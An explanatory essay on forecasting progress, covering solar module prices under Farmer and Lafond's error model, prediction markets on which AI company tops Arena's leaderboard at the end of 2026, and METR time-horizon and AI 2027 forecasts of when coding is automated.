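Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. When they estimated θ from the individual price series, the average was only about 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value as too low to explain the errors. So 0.63 is probably also making up for other things the model leaves out, such as breaks in the trend. A forecaster can still use it, because getting a realistic range matters more than knowing what causes the extra error. If shocks to the AI system in the example were this strongly correlated, its chance of being past the threshold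 would fall again, from 72% to about 69%.

When Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on a longer record, up to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank roughly as they should if drift is constant. If trends had often changed permanently, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. But more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few of the series are long enough to test this.

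### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then used their formula to forecast future prices of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Using 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, they expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year. They gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. For 2025, the formula gives a median of 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars and a 95% range from 5 cents to $1.23.

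The actual price was much lower than the median. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, ITRPV (2026), an annual industry survey, puts the average spot price at the end of 2025 at 9 cents. Consumer prices in the United States rose by a little under 40% from 2013 to 2025, so this is about 6.5 cents in 2013 dollars. The price fell by an average of 19% a year, nearly twice the forecast rate. The formula gave about a 5% chance of a price that low or lower.

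The 2025 price was a mild surprise, a 1-in-20 result. If the forecast had included only volatility, without allowing for drift error or correlated shocks, its standard deviation for 2025 would have been 0.52 on the log scale instead of 0.82, and the same price would have been a 1-in-200 result. One outcome can't show that the wider range was right, but this one fits it much better than the narrower range.

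How surprising the 2025 price is also depends on which price is used. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives average European prices for 2025 of 15 cents for high-efficiency modules and 27 cents for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. In 2013 dollars these are about 11 and 20 cents, and under the formula the chances of prices that low or lower are 16% and 39%. Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices from consulting firms, which don't correspond exactly to either of these. Long published series don't remove the problem. For example, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* combines three sources and switches to European benchmark prices from 2010.

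A glut caused part of the fall. According to Dardour and colleagues, Chinese manufacturers had built too much capacity and often sold modules close to or below the cost of production. ITRPV reports steep price falls in 2023 and 2024, then a rise of about 9% in 2025 after Chinese regulators intervened. Two consecutive years of steep falls fit the pattern of a correlated shock, and some of the fall may reverse without any change in the technology.

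The same method gives the chance that one technology overtakes another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and had no trend. Solar's drift of −0.10 closes that gap in about 11 years, so the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% in 2024. A more volatile competitor doesn't change this date, but it raises the chance that solar is cheaper before then and lowers the chance that it is cheaper afterwards.

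### Time or production

Engineers often relate a technology's cost to how much of it has been produced, instead of to time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Production plausibly affects cost, so Wright's law might give better forecasts than a trend over time.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier data set. Its forecasts were only slightly better than those from a simple time trend, even though they used actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. This is because cumulative production usually grows at a steady exponential rate, so it carries nearly the same information as the date. For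 solar modules, the drift was −0.1209 a year when based on production and −0.1213 when based on time.

The two methods give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially, as may now be happening with solar modules. World module shipments were 703 gigawatts in 2024 and 706 in 2025, according to ITRPV. Cumulative shipments grew by about 29% in 2025, less than the 37% a year that Lafond and colleagues assumed. If shipments stayed flat in 2026, cumulative shipments would grow by 22%, and Wright's law would predict a price fall of about 7%, compared with 11% for the time trend.

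An AI forecast that relates capability to computing power has the same structure. It differs from an ordinary trend forecast only if the growth of computing power changes, and then the forecaster must also predict that change, which adds another source of error.

### Technologies that kept improving

Farmer and Lafond used the full price records to select the 53 technologies that were improving, then tested forecasts from dates within those records. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would be selected. The 13 they excluded include crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. Many people once expected nuclear power to become cheap, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

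The database was biased even before this step, because its compilers took whatever series they could find in the literature, and researchers seldom publish cost curves for products that failed. Lafond and colleagues say that their similar data set probably has a strong sample bias. The database is also narrow. Of its 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of many raw materials. Farmer and Lafond's results hold when they remove half of the technologies at random, but this test can't reveal a bias that all the technologies share.

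How much this matters for an AI milestone depends on the record of past progress. The system in the example gained 6 doublings in 3 years, and its drift is more than four standard errors above zero, so it would easily pass the same filter. But the data contain few technologies whose progress was fast and then stopped, so the error formula probably gives that outcome too little weight. A forecaster can correct for this by adding a separate chance that progress stops now. If that chance is 10%, the 72% forecast falls to about 65%.

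People also choose which AI measures to follow. A test on which models barely improve gets little attention, and a run of good results often leads people to ask when models will reach some level. The record may then be a hot streak, like Carlsen's in 2019.

### Applying the method to AI

AI prices seem a natural candidate for this kind of forecast. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The price halved nearly six times in three years, or about twice a year, which is faster than the price of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data fell.

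The study also finds a structural break in May 2024, so the earlier trend may be a poor guide to what follows. A forecaster could use only the 1.8 years since the break. If the break applied to the worked example and the drift stayed at 2 doublings a year, the shorter record would raise s from 0.46 to 0.60 but lower the chance only from 72% to about 70%. If the drift since the break were 1.5 doublings a year, the chance would be 45%, so the choice of which years to average can matter more than the error formula.

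The median price also covers a changing set of models, whichever are on sale, at prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. It falls when providers add small, cheap models as well as when the same ability gets cheaper. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while the database recorded only their cost. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a much better unit because it stays the same for decades.

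Benchmark scores are harder still to forecast, because developers revise the tests and replace them once models score near the top. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends that every dated forecast specify the benchmark version and how its scores relate to those of earlier versions. It also recommends that forecasters check their methods by backtesting, as Farmer and Lafond did with prices. A version change in the middle of a three-year record could look like several months of progress, and all of that false gain would be included in the estimated drift, which depends only on the first and last scores in the record.

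The technology data also suggest that the worked example's volatility of 0.8 may be too low. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating volatility to the rate of improvement. For something that improves by 2 doublings a year, one curve gives a volatility of about 0.9 doublings and the other about 1.5. These would put the chance at 69% and 62% respectively, before any allowance for correlated shocks. Both volatilities are extrapolated well beyond the data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved by only 1.2 doublings a year.

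## Prediction markets on which company will have the best AI model

Bets on the best AI model avoid many of the measurement problems of AI prices and benchmarks because their rules specify one leaderboard, which setting to use and when to check it. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays a dollar for each contract on the company that ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2026. Kalshi runs a similar contract on companies and another on individual models, and checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. A forecaster therefore knows the leader's margin in points and the exact deadline, much as in a basketball game.

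### Ratings, ties and margins of error

Arena computes its scores with a Bradley–Terry model, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Text Arena (Coding)*. This statistical method assigns each AI model a strength, and the chance that voters prefer one model to another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The scores use the chess rating scale, so a model should win 52% of the votes against a rival 15 points below it and 56% against one 40 points below. The calculation treats each model's strength as fixed, unlike a chess player's, and Arena fits all the scores together from all the votes.

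On December 5, 2025, LMArena's leaderboard, then called *Text Arena* (2025), ranked Google first with a score of 1491 ± 7 and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, second with 1481 ± 7. Each score was based on about 14,000 votes. A model with 75,000 votes had a margin of ±4.

Arena's "Rank (UB)" takes these margins into account. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range lies above its own. Google's range that day was 1484 to 1498 and xAI's was 1474 to 1488, so the ranges overlapped and both companies had a rank of 1. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, such a tie goes to the model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes, then to the one released earlier. Polymarket also breaks ties in rank by score, using the unrounded digits, and then by the alphabetical order of the companies' names.

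Under this rule, the highest-scoring model always wins. No other model's range can lie entirely above its range, so it always has a rank of 1, and it then wins the tiebreak. The payout is the same whether it leads by one point or thirty.

Ties matter much more in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract that pays if a company ranks first on any day before a given date, because a tie doesn't pay. Google's 10-point lead in December 2025 would not have been enough, because when each score has a margin of ±7, the lead has to exceed 14 points to avoid a tie.

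The year-end contracts use the list without style control, a correction introduced by LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1539 without the correction on November 24, 12 points more than on the main list Arena (2026) published two days earlier. A forecaster who reads the wrong list could get the lead badly wrong.

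### How the prices moved

Kalshi's contract for the end of 2025 opened in November 2024 with OpenAI's ChatGPT as the favorite. *Prediction markets*, a December 2025 newsletter article by Kubinec, describes how the prices then changed. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, and briefly led both ChatGPT and Gemini. Google's price was rising well before it released Gemini 3 in November, and then jumped to over 91%. Google won the December 2025 contracts on both exchanges.

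The same article reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. Anthropic won both times. The two misses amount to little more than one, because a single release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, probably decided both. Kalshi's contracts on individual models paid out on a version of it at the end of every month from February to June.

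Prices for the end of 2026 are harder to track because few people traded these contracts early in the year. Most of the Kalshi prices in the table come from sites that republish them, including Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, Octagon AI and PredictMarketCap. The July prices come from Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model*, a page about Polymarket's contract. The dates are approximate, and dashes mark missing prices.

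| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About January 24 | Kalshi | – | 51% | – | 24% | Solflare |
| By February 7 | Kalshi | – | 48% | 14% | – | Octagon AI |
| March | Kalshi | 48% | 26% | 14% | 11% | PredictMarketCap |
| By April 3 | Kalshi | 51% | 26% | 15% | – | Solflare |
| By May 13 | Kalshi | 59% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 7.2% | Prediction Hunt |
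| Mid-June | Polymarket | 67% | 15% | 11% | 2.5% | Polymarket |
| About July 30 | Polymarket | – | 12% | 9% | 3% | Orrery |

The price of Google's contract nearly halved between early February and March, after the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's then climbed for months without another move of that size. Stern's formula predicts some of this climb, because a lead is more likely to hold as the remaining time shrinks. 商傳媒 reported that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls, and brought it back on July 1. The suspension seems to have had little effect on the market, as the Google and OpenAI contracts were both slightly cheaper at the end of July than in mid-June.

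Google, which traders had priced at 12 cents in July, overtook Anthropic in the fall. According to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 27 and took first place with 1509 points. Four days later Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it with 1525, and on October 29 Gemini 4 Carbon raised the top score to 1528. 商傳媒 reported that by October 13, Polymarket's contract for the end of October had Google at 70% and Anthropic at 23%. Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, had lifted Meta only from about 1.5% to 3.5%.

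Google won in October, which ended a run of eight monthly wins for Anthropic. On November 24, Google's models held the top three places, and its price in the end-of-November market was 97.25%. DeFi Rate listed no December prices at that point.

In mid-May, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, which covered being first at any time during the year, had Google at 77% and OpenAI at 41%. Kalshi's prices for being first on December 31 were then 18.5% and 17.8%. By the reflection principle, two equal competitors on a continuous path would each be twice as likely to lead at some point as to lead at the end. The ratio here was more than two for OpenAI and about four for Google. With several strong rivals, a company may well lead for a few weeks and then lose first place, so a ratio above two makes sense, but four looks high. People had traded only $14,247 on the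 whole Polymarket contract, and traders on the two exchanges may have disagreed.

The any-time and year-end contracts are easy to confuse. On one price tracker, Google ranged from 28% to 82% over the 47 days to mid-June. That range fits the any-time contract, which opened on April 30, far better than the year-end contract, where Google's price was below 20%.

### The volatility behind a price

Stern's formula turns a lead and a volatility into a probability. Polson and Stern ran it in the other direction: they took the probability from the betting odds and solved for the volatility. The result is the *implied volatility*, the volatility at which the model's probability equals the quoted price. Without drift, the chance p of finishing ahead is Φ(L/(σ√T)). So L/(σ√T) must equal Φ⁻¹(p), the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the probability p, and therefore:

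σ = L / (Φ⁻¹(p) × √T)

On November 24, the November contract had six days (0.2 months) left, and Google's price was 97.25%. On the list without style control, Google's best model had 1539 points and its third-best had 1523. No other company could have had more than 1523, so Google's lead was at least 16 points. Φ⁻¹(0.9725) is 1.92 and √0.2 is 0.447, so a 16-point lead gives an implied volatility of σ = 16/(1.92 × 0.447), or about 19 points a month. If the lead was 24 points, the implied volatility was about 28 points a month.

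At the same volatility, the change in the lead over the 37 days from November 24 to December 31 would have a standard deviation of about 21 points. A 16-point lead would then have a 78% probability of holding at the end of the year.

The Arena contract has only one betting price, where the Super Bowl has two, so the forecaster has to assume a value for the drift. Zero is reasonable over six days but could be badly wrong over several months if one company is improving faster than the others.

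The formula also fails when the leader's price is below 50%. In March Anthropic was ahead, but its year-end price on Kalshi was 48%. Φ⁻¹(0.48) is negative, so the implied volatility would be negative, which is impossible. The formula assumes only two competitors and no drift, so the leader is always the favorite. With three or four strong rivals, a leader can easily be more likely to lose first place than to keep it. Prices on Solflare in late January fit this explanation. Google was at 97% to be first at the end of that month and 51% at the end of the year. With the volatility implied by the 97%, the two-competitor formula would give 61% for the end of the year.

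When the price is just above 50%, volatility can be calculated from it, but the result is nearly useless. For a given lead and remaining time, a price of 52% implies a volatility two and a half times as high as a price of 55% does, and a three-cent difference can easily come from something other than the traders' view of the race.

The spread between what buyers offer and what sellers ask can distort a listed price, and the last trade may be old. Partly for these reasons, the companies' prices often add up to more than a dollar, though only one of them can win. The five prices that Prediction Hunt lists for May add up to 106%, and dividing by that total lowers Anthropic's from 59% to 55%. In PredictMarketCap's figures for Polymarket's June contract, four prices add up to 116%, and the same correction lowers Anthropic's from 57% to 49%. This correction is rough because the excess may not be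 spread evenly, and long shots are often overpriced.

Someone who paid 67 cents in June would also have to wait until the end of the year for any money, giving up about a cent and a half in interest at a 4% annual rate.

In the markets with the least trading, a price may contain almost no information. When Google was at 15% on Polymarket in June, people had traded $726 on its contract. At the end of July, Orrery showed prices of 50 cents for placeholder names such as "Company B", though nobody had traded on them. The monthly contracts are a better source. People traded over $4 million on Polymarket's contracts for October.

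Adding up the prices of Anthropic's listed models on Kalshi doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because an unlisted model can win. In July, September and October 2026, the winning model wasn't among those Kalshi had listed, so every listed model contract lost.

### Why releases break the small-step assumption

With an implied volatility of 19 points a month, the lead should move by about 9 points in a typical week, but it moves far less between releases. Google's lead over Meta went from 15 points to 16 between the weekly tables that IT之家 published on November 16 and 23. Opus 5.5 lost 2 points in the eight weeks after its release, and Argon lost 5, but Argon's release had immediately raised the top score by 16. Nearly all of the 19 points must therefore come from the risk that a rival releases a better model, which the formula converts into daily fluctuations that don't exist.

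Suppose one month remains before the deadline and the leader releases nothing in that time. A rival releases models at random times, once every four months on average, and each release adds 40 points to its best score. The rival's expected number of releases in the month is ¼, so the chance of none is e^(−1/4), or 78%. The chance of exactly one is 19%, and the chance of two or more is 3%.

A company that leads by 20 points keeps first place only if there is no release, so its chance is 78%. The chance is the same with a 35-point lead, because one release adds 40 points, enough to overcome either lead. With a 45-point lead, the company stays ahead after one release but not two, so its chance is 97%.

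A comparison with Brownian motion requires matching the mean and variance. The rival gains ¼ × 40 = 10 points on average, with a variance of ¼ × 40² = 400, or a standard deviation of 20. The leader's chance is then Φ((L − 10)/20).

| Lead | With releases | Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 40% |
| 20 | 78% | 69% |
| 35 | 78% | 89% |
| 45 | 97% | 96% |
| 60 | 97% | 99% |

Brownian motion overstates the chance that the rival overcomes a lead of 20 points and understates the chance that it overcomes a lead of 35. The rival gains either nothing or at least 40 points, so its chance of overcoming either lead is the same, 22%. The bell curve places a good deal of probability on gains in between, which makes the chance 31% for a lead of 20 and 11% for a lead of 35.

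The bell curve's estimate rises smoothly with the lead, while the true chance stays at 78% until the lead reaches 40 points, then jumps to 97%. The estimate is therefore too low for leads below about 25 points, too high from there to 40, too low from 40 to 49, and too high above 49. The worst errors are at very small leads. A 5-point lead gives almost no advantage if scores fluctuate daily, but it is as good as a 35-point lead if nothing changes until the next release.

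Real releases vary in size. If each adds 40 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15, the leader's chances at leads of 20, 35 and 45 points become 80%, 85% and 90%. Brownian motion with the same mean and variance gives 68%, 88% and 95%, which is too low at 20 points and too high at 35 and 45. The error still changes sign, but at 35 points it is smaller than when all releases were the same size.

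Some releases don't raise their company's best score. In the week to November 22, three new models joined Arena's main list with 1513, 1503 and 1490 points, according to IT之家. None of them took first place, and Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored below the company's own Opus 5.5. If half of the rival's releases in the example failed to raise its best score, the chance that a lead of 20 or 35 points holds would rise from 78% to 88%. But with three independent rivals like the original one, the chance would be only 47%, so a leader's price can fall below 50% even a month before the deadline.

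With more time, the difference between the two methods usually shrinks. Over a year, the rival would make three releases on average, and for a lead of 100 points the jump model gives 42% and Brownian motion gives 39%. If every release is the same size, the two answers can still differ widely when the lead is just above or below a multiple of 40 points.

The monthly results allow a rough check on how often releases change the leading company. In DeFi Rate's list of Polymarket winners, the same company won both months in 12 of the 14 pairs of consecutive months from August 2025 to October 2026, or 86%. At that rate, Google would have about an 84% chance of still being first 37 days after November 24, a little above the 78% from implied volatility. The 84% is very uncertain because it is based on only two changes, and it ignores the size of Google's lead.

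### Knowing when the next release comes

The 78% in the example is right for a forecaster who knows only how often the rival releases models. Knowing the date of the last release would change the answer. If the rival kept exactly to its four-month schedule, a 20-point lead would be completely safe for the next month when the last release was one month ago, but certain to disappear within that month when it was three and a half months ago. Brownian motion can't represent this well because all the risk is concentrated around one date.

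A forecaster can estimate, for each rival, the chance that a new model will be on the list by the deadline and the chance that it will beat the leader if it is. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that rival. For example, if the only rival has a 60% chance of releasing a model in time and that model would have a 50% chance of beating the leader, the risk is 30%, so the leader has a 70% chance of keeping first place.

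That was also Google's price on October 13, with 18 days left. If a release that takes first place is equally likely on any day, this price implies one every 50 days on average, and the November 24 price implies one every seven months. Assuming the 16-point lead that Argon had at its release, the October price implies a volatility of about 39 points a month, twice the November figure. Traders may have thought a strong release from Anthropic was more likely in late October than in the last week of November, which would explain the difference without any change in the general pace of progress. Or the lead on the uncorrected list may have been smaller in October.

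Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives the date each model joined each list, so a forecaster can measure how often a company has added models. News about models in development is also useful, such as 商傳媒's report in August that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was struggling to meet internal performance targets.

A model counts only once it is on Arena's list, and Arena doesn't add it until it has received enough votes. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and it was on the list dated November 22, but a model released on December 30 could easily be too late. A model doesn't have to be available to everyone to count. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google launched Carbon to selected users only on October 28, and that it was first on Arena a day later.

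The companies know far more than outside forecasters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some had tested models privately on Arena and published scores selectively, so they could know roughly how a model would rank before anyone else knew it existed. Employees could profit from this knowledge by betting. Kubinec describes suspicions about a group that made over $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025, though he doubts that insiders would risk their jobs for so little. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article for the technology publication The Information, Drew reports that companies are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

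If insiders trade, the price may move before any public news, and an outsider who relies on average release rates should be slow to bet against that move. Prices can also move fast once information arrives. Struct, a site that lists trades, shows a contract on whether the next Gemini model would enter Arena's leaderboard with a score of at least 1510, a bet on the size of a single jump. In May, the price of "No" ranged from 33 to 96 cents within about a day.

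OpenAI's newest models are one source of uncertainty for the end of 2026. On November 19, Arena added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to its coding index, which doesn't affect the year-end contracts. They would take first place from Google only if they joined the text list by December 31 and scored above Carbon, which had 1539 points there on November 24.

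## Forecasts of when AI will automate coding

The rules of the Arena bets specify a score, a list and an hour. Nobody has written such rules for the automation of coding, so each forecaster has to choose a threshold, and two people who agree about the pace of progress can still forecast dates years apart. Many of these forecasts start from the *task time horizon*, METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle.

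### Measuring the time horizon

METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds on the short ones and fails on the long ones, so METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, regardless of how long the model itself takes. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which is usually about a fifth as long.

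In March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled around every seven months over the previous six years. That August, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data, estimated that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable share of computing power.

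The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase per year. The best public models reach a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more certain than the 27-hour figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Such an error multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, so it changes the gap but not the drift. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four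 months of progress.

Time horizon estimates are even less certain for the newest models because long tasks are scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had expected the best time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR then changed its tasks, so the 12-hour estimate from February and the 27-hour estimate from November are not directly comparable. Comparing them anyway would suggest little more than one doubling in nine months, less than half the pace METR reports.

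Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of task length, so a constant drift describes recent progress better than it describes the whole record.

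### An uncertain threshold

If coding counts as automated when an AI has a time horizon of one work-month (167 hours), getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27) = 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the threshold is ten work-years (20,000 hours), it takes 9.5 doublings, or 34 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months, to either figure.

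A forecaster who is unsure which threshold is right can average the first-passage probabilities for all of them, weighting each by the chance that its threshold is the right one. In the next table, the remaining time is two years and the drift is 3.33 doublings a year, which corresponds to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The last two columns use volatilities of 1 and 2 doublings a year.

| Threshold | Gap in doublings | Time at the current pace | Chance, volatility 1 | Chance, volatility 2 |
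|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 2.6 | 9 months | over 99% | 96% |
| 1 work-year | 6.2 | 22 months | 67% | 65% |
| 10 work-years | 9.5 | 34 months | 3% | 20% |
| Each equally likely | – | – | 56% | 60% |

Doubling the volatility moves the answer by four percentage points. Choosing one threshold instead of another can move it from 3% to nearly 100%.

The probabilities have to be averaged, rather than the thresholds. The three thresholds average about 7,400 hours, which is close to the longest of them, so the chance of reaching that average within two years is only 18%. Error in the drift, which mattered a lot for technology prices, would widen the spread further, but over two years it would have to be very large to matter as much as the threshold does.

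The threshold is hard to set because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress recently sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may be slower on work that depends on judgment. In one of METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

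Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference by comparing METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if coding is automated only when AI can do a month of the companies' internal work, the date is a year and a half later at METR's doubling rate. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, which would make the delay longer.

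He discusses several weaknesses in his comparison. Anthropic has published less of this data and may be further ahead. Some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which could badly distort an 80% measure. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI would barely reach 80%. Still, the internal figures come from work that companies want done, and a forecaster who ignores them is assuming that success on METR's tasks carries over to that work.

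### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario's dates.

The milestone is a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer at the leading AI company. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies at that speed as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't require the AI to choose research ideas.

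The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. Each simulated future goes through these steps, where the ranges are meant to contain the true value with 80% probability:

1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.
2. Draw a threshold. Lifland's median is 10 work-years, with a range from 1 work-month to 1,200 work-years. Jurkovic's is 1.5 work-months, with a range from 16 hours to 2 work-years.
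3. Draw the current doubling time. The median is 4.5 months and the range is 2.5 to 9.
4. Draw the shape of the trend. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more.
5. Add the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough, with a median of 4 months.
6. Subtract the lead of companies' internal models over their public ones, with a median of 1.2 months.
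7. Shorten the wait to allow for AI's growing contribution to AI research, and record the date.

The probability of meeting a deadline is the share of thousands of simulated runs that finish before it. Each path is smooth, with none of the volatility described in earlier sections, so all of the spread in dates comes from uncertainty about the inputs.

That simplification is reasonable for Lifland's threshold. His range of 1 work-month to 1,200 work-years covers 13.8 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings. A volatility of 1 doubling a year would take 29 years to produce as much uncertainty.

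For real work, measured by how long the best people take when they have strong incentives, his median requirement was 6 months. He raised it to 10 years to convert it to METR's tasks and its way of timing people. This conversion alone adds more than four doublings.

The median inputs show how much the shape of the trend matters. This table covers steps 1 to 4 only, counting from March 2025.

| Doubling time | Months to 1.5 work-months | Months to 10 work-years |
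|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 71 | 168 |

Lifland and Jurkovic's second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has also tested people. They extrapolate to the date when AI matches the best humans on these tasks, probably in 2026, and then list what such an AI would still lack. They estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's median estimates are 18 months for handling longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without outside feedback, and about 7 for cost and speed. Smaller gaps and a 5.5-month allowance for anything overlooked bring the sum of his medians to about 42 months. The simulation then works through these months of progress at an increasing rate as AI takes over more of the research.

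This approach splits the difficulty of real work into separate items that people can debate, and Lifland gives it more weight. But the estimates for most of the items are guesses. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, using the same list, allowed 18 months for working without feedback and 11 for large codebases, and their medians add up to about 75 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic report medians and 80% ranges. If the ranges leave out 10% of the probability at each end, these forecasts give the following probabilities by deadline.

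| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, METR trend, April 2025 | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Lifland, METR trend, May 2025 | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| Lifland, list of gaps, April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2028 | after 2050 |
| Lifland, list of gaps, May 2025 | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |
| Lifland, overall, April 2025 | 2026 | 2030 | after 2050 |
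| Jurkovic, overall, April 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 |
| FutureSearch, overall, April 2025 | 2027 | 2033 | after 2050 |

The overall forecasts also account for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. All these distributions have a long tail on the late side, so the most likely year comes well before the median. In the May version of the trend model, the most likely year was still 2027, though the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was below 50%. Readers who took *AI 2027* as a median forecast would see later dates as a retreat from that forecast.

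The trend model's median became 18 months later between April and May, and hardly any of that change came from new evidence about AI. Lifland had revised the model after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. A better treatment of diminishing returns in research alone added 13 months. Changing the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5 would add about as much over the 16 doublings needed to go from a time horizon of 15 minutes to one of 10 work-years.

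### Growth faster than exponential

If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the series sums to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so a trend that begins in March 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028.

The blogger titotal objected to this curve in a long critique of the model in 2025. Some inputs that should matter a great deal barely affect the forecast. On the median inputs, the AI reaches 10 work-years after 37 months and 1,200 work-years after 41. If it started from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, making it sixty times less capable, it would reach 10 work-years only four months later. The date depends largely on the assumed 10%. With 5%, the time to 10 work-years rises from 37 months to 51, and the date of the infinite time horizon moves to late 2032.

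Lifland answers part of this in his notes on the May 2025 version. He argues that someone who starts the model from a much lower time horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already faster than exponential, because the reasons for expecting such growth are stronger for long tasks. In the revised trend model, only 25% of runs start on the faster curve, and the chance of switching to it rises with the time horizon. This change added five months to the median.

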